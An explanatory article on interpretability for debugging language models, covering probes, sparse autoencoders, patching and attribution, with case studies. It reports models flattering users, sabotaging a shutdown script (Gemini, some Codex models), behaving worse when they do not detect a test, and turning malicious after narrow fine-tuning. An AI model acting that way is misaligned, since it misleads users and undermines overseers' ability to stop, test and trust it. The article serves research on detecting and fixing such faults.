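# Using interpretability to debug AI models: how findings are validated, how they go wrong, and how much weight they deserve

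## What it means to debug a model from the inside

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output, and the parts that compute them. The field began as research, but in the last few years AI companies have also used its methods for debugging, which means finding out why a model misbehaves and fixing it. People in the field disagree about whether the methods are reliable enough for this. To follow the disagreement, one needs to know what the methods are and what each can establish.

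### A fault without a faulty line

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Its narrowest form, sycophantic agreement, is also the easiest to study. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answers "helium" to a multiple-choice question but switches to "hydrogen" when the user adds that he believes that is the answer.

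In ordinary software, a programmer would look for the instruction that caused this fault. But a language model's code only specifies which multiplications and additions to carry out. How the model responds to a question depends on billions of numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts a little at a time until the outputs score well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

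Looking at single neurons doesn't help either, because many of them respond to several unrelated things, and what matters is usually which neurons fire together. In Astral Codex Ten's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active. Whatever makes the model side with the user is somewhere among these combinations, but none of them is labeled.

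A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The last token's activation after the final layer determines which token comes next.

### From symptom to regression test

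Debugging a model runs through the same stages as debugging any other software: symptom, reproduction, candidate cause, confirmation, fix and regression test.

In the GPT-4o case, the sycophancy became clear only after two days of wider use. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

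Reproducing a reported failure means building cases that reliably trigger it, along with matched cases that don't. Chen and colleagues started from 2,476 questions in the sciences, medicine and engineering, and kept those that a model answered correctly unaided but got wrong once the user named a wrong option. They also built a control in which the user offers no opinion and the letters of two options are swapped, so the model's answer moves from D to B because the correct option has a new letter. Changes inside the network that occur in both conditions probably have to do with picking an answer, so the ones to investigate are those that occur only when the user gives an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a conversational version with 3,000 examples, in which the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, the user pushes back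 with one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study writes the next reply.

The choice of test cases affects which components an analysis identifies. Chen and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on the switch to the wrong answer. When they changed how the user phrased his opinion, eight of the top ten heads stayed the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, four did. So two complaints about similar behavior can have different internal causes, and reproducing only one of them may lead to a partial fix.

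OpenAI suspected that the cause was in training. The update had added a reward signal (a score that training tries to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Confirming this would require showing that the changes caused the sycophancy, for instance by retraining the model without them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no such experiment. To fix the problem, it first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and then spent about a day returning to the previous version. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process as a regression test, a check that reruns an old failure on every new version. The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of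 this personality bug to a good outage postmortem.

All of this took place outside the network. OpenAI's explanation concerns the training recipe, and the rollback removed the fault along with the update's other changes. Debugging from the inside means looking for the internal components that lead the model to replace a correct answer with the user's wrong one. The stages of debugging are the same, but the possible causes are different, and so are the experiments that can confirm them.

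### Presence, use and control

Suppose an analyst finds that the user's mistaken answer can be read from the activations halfway through the model. The analyst might then make at least three different claims: that the information is present there, that the model's ordinary computation of its answer depends on that information, or that the analyst can control the model's answer by changing it. People easily confuse these claims, and much of the trouble in later debugging starts with that confusion.

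Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations occur together with the behaviour. The second covers interventions, such as whether the behaviour changes when someone alters the activations. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the answer to a particular prompt would have been different without a certain activation. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. Claims about presence need evidence of association, claims about control need interventions, and claims about use, in the strict sense, need counterfactual evidence. That evidence is exceptionally hard to get, so in practice researchers approximate it by testing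 whether removing a component removes the behaviour and whether putting it back restores the behaviour.

This confusion is common in published papers. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are interpreted, and they attributed the mismatch to an immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

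### The tools, and what each can establish

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To train one, researchers collect activations from many prompts, label each prompt (say, by the wrong answer the user favoured) and fit the classifier to predict the label. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. For one group of heads in the earlier layers, which they named opinion heads, the probes recovered the user's wrong answer well and the correct answer much less well. This is evidence that the outputs of those heads contain information about the user's answer, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

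Probes detect only what their makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which starts without labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Analysts usually label each direction, or latent, by the texts that activate it most. If those texts were all excessive praise, the label might be "flattery". OpenAI found a latent in GPT-4o that it called a "misaligned persona". Such a label summarises a correlation, so, like a probe's result, it is evidence that the concept is present in the model.

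Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model, usually before and after a training step, much as a programmer compares two versions of a file. If a chatbot became sycophantic after an update, it would be natural to suspect the latents whose activity rose most. But a diff only establishes that a difference is present. Two OpenAI researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour.

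Activation readers use a language model to describe activations in words. In an early version, the patchscope, a researcher copies an activation from one run into a second run, possibly of a different model, with a prompt that elicits a description of the activation. Other activation readers are language models trained specifically for this task. Given an activation from the hydrogen example, an activation reader might produce "the user thinks it is hydrogen". This output is evidence about what information is present in the activation, but it doesn't show what the original model did with that information.

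To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene in its computation. The simplest way is ablation, which means removing the component's contribution, or replacing it with its average, and seeing what the model loses. When Chen and colleagues ablated a small set of opinion heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared, while accuracy on questions without a stated opinion barely fell. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads.

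Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Chen and colleagues took the last token's activation from a run without an opinion and inserted it, one layer at a time, into the run with the user's wrong opinion. They scored how far this restored the original answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Recovery began at around layer 12. In the control with swapped letters, it jumped only at layer 17, so the opinion seems to enter several layers before the model retrieves an answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that patching from the neutral run into the opinion run cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and that the reverse swap raised it to 47%. Such results support the claim that the model uses the patched component on the prompts tested, but they do not show that the component is the only route to the behaviour.

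Ablating every latent separately would take one run of the model for each, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with two million. Attribution estimates the result instead. Let $a$ be the activation at a token, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on an unwanted completion, where a lower loss means a more probable completion. Replacing the latent's value by its average would then raise the loss by roughly

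$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

A latent's score is high when it is more active than usual and its activity makes the unwanted completion more probable. In a case of "undesirable validation" of users' beliefs, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 148 pairs of completions, each with one bad and one appropriate completion of the same prompt. They took the difference between the two scores so that whatever the completions had in common would largely cancel out. The result estimates how much the model uses each latent, and it is accurate only where the gradient stays nearly constant between the latent's actual value and its average.

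A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They test whether the network uses these components together by running many ablations and patches. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual checks: whether the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour, includes unnecessary parts, or leaves out parts that matter. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes a set of heads that carry a signal marking a statement as false, both when a model judges a bare claim and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%.

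Ablating Pandey's heads makes a model agree more, while ablating those of Chen and colleagues makes it agree less. These findings are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Pandey looked for heads that respond differently to true and false opinions, whereas Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness instead of the user's view. The sycophancy circuit a researcher finds depends partly on which prompts are compared.

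Finally, steering adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracts one. Its success is evidence that the direction can control the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Adding certain latents at every token moved these models back towards good behaviour, but subtracting many of the most effective ones from the original, well-behaved model did little to make it misbehave.

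### Research probe and engineering instrument

A mechanic who reads zero volts across a car battery replaces the battery. He knows roughly how far off the meter can be, a colleague would get the same reading, the car starts once the new battery is in, and the measurement cost less than swapping parts at random. Results from an exploratory research tool don't justify acting on them in this way. They may suggest a hypothesis, but someone still has to test it. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat the first description of any network component as a hypothesis, and they regret how often researchers have mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

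Until recently, the difference between an interesting hypothesis and a confirmed diagnosis mattered little outside the research community. In 2025 and 2026, money began to depend on it. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of a flaw in the model's character. Anthropic examined internal activations in a safety audit of its model Claude, and Goodfire now markets Silico, a platform for debugging models. Some researchers were also losing patience with understanding for its own sake. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued for work on specific problems with measurable results, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) described growing concern that much of the field's work had had no practical effect. A customer who pays for a diagnosis, or a laboratory that delays a release because of one, needs evidence that it is correct.

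An interpretability method earns the name of instrument, then, if it meets four demands:

1. Its users know its error rate: how often it misses a fault that is there, and how often it reports one that is not.
2. It is repeatable, so that a second run or a second analyst arrives at the same finding.
3. It correctly predicts what a change to the model will do, to the faulty behaviour and to the rest.
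4. It has an advantage over cheaper methods, such as reading the outputs, rewriting the prompt or retraining.

The demand for an error rate is familiar from medical testing, where a positive result means little unless we know how often healthy people test positive. The other demands closely resemble criteria from Orgad and colleagues, who ask that explanations stay stable across random seeds and slight changes of input, and that intervening on a component produce the predicted change without affecting unrelated behaviour. They also want interpretability methods to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, since comparing them only with one another amounts to "grading on a curve". Prompting was effective in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI removed much of the harm on a Sunday night by editing the system prompt, before it had fully worked out what had gone wrong.

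## Deciding whether to look inside at all

Before examining a misbehaving model's internals, an engineer can count and compare outputs, read logs, search the training data, or rerun the model with a different prompt. Researchers call these methods black-box because they work without access to the activations, and they call methods that use activations or weights white-box. White-box methods usually take more work, because they involve recording activations, training probes or SAEs on them, and running interventions. So the first decision is whether black-box methods are likely to find the cause.

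### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a bug in a commercial product, and reports no use of the model's internals. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming. OpenAI looked for the cause only with GPT-5.4, when creature metaphors became even more common.

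The first clue came from sorting the outputs by personality setting. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which changed the system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt included an instruction to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. If the model's use of the word had simply reflected an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

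The prompt couldn't explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs for the same task and reward signals score them. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with the creature words. The task can't account for the difference in score, since it was the same for both outputs, but something that tends to accompany those words, such as a more whimsical style, still could.

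But goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it, and it suspected a feedback loop. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Some of these outputs then become examples for the next round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many goblins and gremlins. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

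This diagnosis is more specific than the one OpenAI gave for the sycophantic GPT-4o, because it identifies the reward signal and the data that carried the habit forward. It still rests on correlations, and OpenAI again reports no retraining without the suspected reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to instruct it in Codex not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, as quoted in Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

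White-box methods would probably have added little. A latent for mythical creatures would have shown that GPT-5.4 was representing goblins, which was already plain from its answers, but the cause lay in the training process. The case was also unusually favourable to black-box methods, because the symptom was a word that a script can count and because OpenAI had the logs, the reward signals and the training data. Someone who finds a fault in a downloaded open model has none of these records but does have the weights, so looking inside may be the easier option.

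### Simple methods first

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) turns this kind of case into a general policy. The post announced that completely reverse-engineering neural networks would no longer be the main goal of the company's interpretability team. The team was disappointed by its progress, and most of its techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that had become important, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and external tools.

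Its replacement has two parts. One is "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods on a problem first and developing something complicated only after they have failed. The team's list of simple methods includes prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and forcing the first words of an answer to see how the model continues. It also includes probing and steering, which use the model's internals, so the team's distinction is between simple and elaborate methods.

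The other part is to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly, such as recognising deception in future systems. Researchers can judge a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. The team regrets not having done this with SAEs. For much of 2024 it had improved how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few latents they need. After the first six months, it had learned little about whether SAEs made models easier to understand, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice.

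The policy also affects what counts as confirmation of a diagnosis. Google DeepMind wants researchers to validate their findings by showing an effect on the model's behaviour. For example, an analyst might report that a latent has causal effects and that its top examples all seem to involve being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than a demonstration that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail people more often. Anyone can check the second claim by measuring how often the model blackmails people.

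### Why Gemini resisted being switched off

The team's best example of method minimalism concerns a fault that sounds as if it has deep internal causes. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find out why, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

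In this environment, the model works in a simulated computer terminal and solves maths problems. It runs a command to fetch each new problem until it receives the message "Done", and only then submits its answers. The third time it runs the command, the terminal displays a warning that the next call will shut the machine down. If the model carries on as instructed, it cannot submit its answers. But it can tamper with the script that performs the shutdown.

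Google DeepMind first read what the model had written in its reasoning just after the warning. Whenever it failed to comply, it had said that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that Gemini didn't know which instruction came first, and the team tested the idea by changing the instructions, with 1,000 episodes per version:

| Version of the task | Share of episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
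|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, even if the model only looked at a list of files before complying. The instructions that produced full compliance in Gemini also produced it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes.

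The control in the last row is persuasive, since a model determined to survive has as much reason to resist after the maths as during it. But the rise from 84% to 100% can't be attributed to the stated priority alone, because the new prompt also included an instruction to keep running the command. That instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. And even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

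Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its environment and found that it also worked less well there than the team's own wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, confirms that small changes to the prompt have a large effect. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though one would expect it to have more authority there. Google DeepMind concluded that this environment is too sensitive to wording to show whether a model has a mild preference for its own survival.

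One commenter on the post argued from the same data that the model does reason that a shutdown would keep it from its goal, but gives more weight to an explicit order. If so, developers could patch each such case with another instruction and leave the reasoning intact. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by a model trying to finish the particular task it was given, so he no longer saw the case as evidence of a general drive. Under both accounts, the model would comply once the order was clear, so the prompting experiments can't distinguish between them. The experiments do show which part of the input controls the behaviour. That was enough to fix the behaviour in this environment, but a developer who wants to know what the model will do in the next one might have to investigate further.

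### Objections to the pragmatic approach

The shutdown study also illustrates a worry about proxy tasks. If researchers had treated the compliance rate as their target, they could have reached 100% by rewording a prompt, without learning anything about how a future model would behave. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models which openly think "I should lie now". Such a detector would score very well on a test made of those cases but miss real strategic deception.

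The team says researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of the people whose results are at stake. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, is more wary of proxy tasks. He prefers to explore a model freely and use an objective task only as a final check. Sometimes optimising for a result would invalidate it. If an analyst wants to know how badly a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, she can optimise how well her steering suppresses that suspicion. If she optimised for bad behaviour instead, she would find it whether or not it was there.

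Others object that the approach yields no understanding. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying internals and still beat black-box methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it explained anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that it looked to him as though everyone had given up, and made a related point about science in general. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years, and people who only pursue work with a foreseeable use may never make discoveries of that kind.

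Google DeepMind concedes part of this. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, and the post says that some of the field should keep doing undirected research, though members of the team disagree about how much. But it thinks researchers already do more of it than the results justify, because they enjoy it. It also denies that proxy tasks exclude understanding, since a task can be to make a prediction that would be false if the explanation were wrong. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model answer them, which anyone can check. Another commenter added that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

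This dispute is mainly about how to spend research money over many years. Yogesh's complaint about baselines is weaker when an engineer has a fault to fix this month, because the engineer's employer pays for the overhead of white-box methods and is entitled to know whether a cheaper method would have worked.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Several groups have made this comparison for SAEs, the most heavily researched of the white-box tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, using Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The first task was to detect whether a text contains a given concept, and the second was to steer the model to work the concept into its answers. The 500 concepts for each task came from the labels of existing SAE latents, and another language model wrote the examples, including 144 per concept for training.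 The test set included negative examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

One of the simplest competitors was difference-in-means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, averages those on texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

To detect the concept in a new activation $h$, one computes $h \cdot w$. The same $w$ serves as the steering direction.

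Wu and colleagues scored detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean, $3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)$, which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions nothing but the Golden Gate Bridge therefore earns no credit if the user asked for a recipe. Averaged over both models, the main results were:

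| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (cheap fine-tuning of a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

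SAE latents lost at both detection and steering when the researchers chose them by their labels. Choosing the latent that best separated the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Much of the detection problem therefore lay in the labels, which an automatic pipeline had written. The detection results as a whole call for some caution, because the method in the last row comes close to the best probes without using the model at all. Evidently, machine-written texts about a concept can be recognized by their vocabulary.

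Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They suspected that SAEs had steered badly because the latents were mislabelled, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A latent was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, the latents then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

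This counters some of the pessimism about whether latents mean what they appear to mean. A latent with a good label pushes the model towards that topic, even when the selection procedure ignores the latent's effect on outputs. But this doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with other methods as debugging tools. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, while an engineer has to debug whatever problem she finds, whether or not the SAE has a good latent for it. The LoRA score they compare against also comes from AxBench's different list of concepts. Prompting scored better with the new labels too, probably because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see its use in research rather than in products.

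Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison for detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying happy tweets. For each task, they found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on up to 128 of them. They compared this classifier with five standard ones trained directly on the activations.

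Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an engineer would get better results by adding SAE classifiers to the other methods available to her. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on test data. Simply counting wins would have been misleading, because anyone who trains enough SAE classifiers will find some that win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly worse than without SAE classifiers.

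They had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a few meaningful latents might keep a classifier from learning accidental patterns in the data. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive ones between 5% and 95%. Neither change gave the SAEs an advantage on average. They also flipped up to half of the labels and compared one SAE classifier with logistic regression, the simplest of the standard methods. The SAE classifier did no better there either. On eight tasks they changed the test data, for example by translating it into another language, and the SAE classifiers often held up worse than logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, reports that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly fooled the researchers until they tried harder to find a strong baseline.

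Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much the same in March 2025 for a task closer to real use. They found that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. This was one reason the team cut back its SAE research. The team knows of one partial exception, the detection of personal information, where SAEs seem to do better overall but worse on English text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper that compares SAEs with random baselines, has since added to the doubts.

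The methods that beat SAEs at detection were mostly probes and differences of means, which also read activations, so none of this is a reason to avoid looking inside the network. An engineer who knows what she is looking for and can collect examples of it does better to train a simple classifier on them than to search a large dictionary for a suitable latent. If she wants to change what the model does, AxBench suggests trying a prompt first.

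### When internals are worth the cost

Black-box debugging depends on informative model output. In the shutdown study, the hypothesis came from the model's written reasoning. Investigators have much less to work with when a model answers without writing out its reasoning or its developer hides that reasoning, and written reasoning might also omit the consideration that decided the answer. Future models may reason in vectors without producing any text. Google DeepMind considers deception in such models an extremely important problem but thinks it is too early to study productively, because nobody knows what the models will look like. White-box methods, in turn, require access to a model's internals. When some of OpenAI's Codex models later continued to resist shutdown despite the clearer instructions, the team lacked that access and could only speculate about the reason.

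Outputs are also a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but its misbehaviour rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests from its activations. More realistic tests would address this without looking inside the model, but they are hard to produce, partly because a model can detect when another language model wrote the test.

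SAEs can also help find faults that nobody has thought of, because they are trained without labels. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they found latents that seemed to indicate whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked simple questions. Google DeepMind thinks this sort of discovery is what SAEs are good for. But simply reading transcripts can also reveal unexpected problems. The team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found signs of something like frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

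Black-box methods are usually cheaper, but internal methods can also save money. Finding one bug may take an afternoon of prompting, but a monitor has to check every conversation a product handles, and having a second language model read them all is expensive. A linear probe uses activations that the model has already computed and needs only a weighted sum of the numbers in each one. In AxBench, probes detected concepts about as well as a prompted language model did, and Smith and colleagues were impressed in their SAE experiments by how good and cheap linear probes are. Developers first have to collect labelled examples, however, and may have to repeat some of that work whenever an update changes the activations.

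## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to an internal cause

Sometimes black-box methods show what a model does wrong and which training data caused it, but don't explain why the data had that effect. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on bad advice about cars or health becomes malicious when people ask it about other things. If a user asks how to make money quickly, it may suggest selling counterfeit goods.

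OpenAI investigated this fault twice in 2025. Its researchers first compared the model's internals before and after the bad training. In a second study, published in December, they needed only the faulty model, and estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to its bad answers.

### Comparing the model before and after

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples per dataset. They asked each copy 44 test questions, and another model graded the answers for malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Most copies trained on bad advice scored around 60%, and the one trained on insecure code scored about 20%. Copies trained on correct answers in the same fields stayed well behaved,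 so the wrong content caused the problem, not fine-tuning itself.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from its middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the test questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and graded the answers. They kept the ten latents that raised misalignment most. The fine-tuned models behaved better when the researchers subtracted these latents.

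The strongest latent was most active on texts in which morally questionable characters say toxic things, so Wang and colleagues called it "toxic persona". Several of the others were related to sarcasm. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o learned during its original training to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning may make such a character more active because that is an easy way to make wrong answers more probable, and this brings out the character's other habits as well. Some evidence from outside the SAE fits this explanation. When OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

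The method can also miss causes, because the latents whose activity increased most were not the ones with the most control over the behaviour. "Toxic persona" had the most control but ranked only tenth by increase in activity, and the next four latents by control ranked 89th, 31st, 55th and 340th. Because steering tests take a lot of compute, Wang and colleagues ran them on fewer than one latent in 2,000, and they would have missed any cause further down the list. A cause could rank that low if fine-tuning left the latent's activity unchanged but altered how later layers respond to it.

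Model diffing also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew the fault, and they had questions that triggered it and a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was also so brief and narrow that the cause of the misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes, whereas a product update usually changes much more.

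### Estimating contributions in a single model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore ranked latents by their estimated effect on the output. They took prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and sampled its answers until they had a good one and a bad one for the same prompt.

The estimate is the attribution shortcut described earlier, which avoids ablating two million latents one by one. At each token of the prompt, it multiplies a slope by a distance:

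$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d\big).$$

The slope $g \cdot d$ is how fast the loss (the negative logarithm of the completion's probability) changes as the activation $a$ moves along the latent's direction $d$. The distance $(a-\bar{a}) \cdot d$ is how far the latent is above its usual level, $\bar{a} \cdot d$. The minus sign is there because resetting the latent moves the activation back. The gradient $g$ only needs to be computed once for all the latents, since the rest is multiplication.

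Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a latent for heated argument is 1.5 above its usual level at some token, so $(a-\bar{a}) \cdot d = 1.5$. For the bad completion, $g \cdot d = -0.4$, which means that more of this latent would lower the loss and make the completion more probable. For the good completion, $g \cdot d = -0.1$. Then

$$\delta_{\text{bad}} = -(-0.4)(1.5) = 0.60, \qquad \delta_{\text{good}} = -(-0.1)(1.5) = 0.15.$$

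According to these estimates, resetting the latent would multiply the probability of the bad completion by about 0.55 ($e^{-0.60}$) and that of the good one by about 0.86 ($e^{-0.15}$). The latent promotes both completions, but the bad one more, and its score is the difference, $0.60 - 0.15 = 0.45$. The factor 1.5 is the same for both because the prompt is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the slopes.

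Taking the difference screens out latents that help with answering in general. A latent that makes the model write in English might have an attribution of 2.0 for both completions, so it would score zero. Multiplying by the latent's activity screens out latents that could have produced the bad answer but didn't. A latent for murder might have a steep slope, but if it is at its usual level on this prompt, it also scores zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the tokens of each prompt and over all pairs, and kept the top 100 latents.

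The scores estimate which latents made bad answers as likely as they were. Because the activations come only from the prompt, a latent that becomes active only after the model has begun a bad answer gets no score. The scores also can't explain why the model answered the same prompt badly on one occasion and well on another, because the prompt activations were identical and the answers differed only through random sampling.

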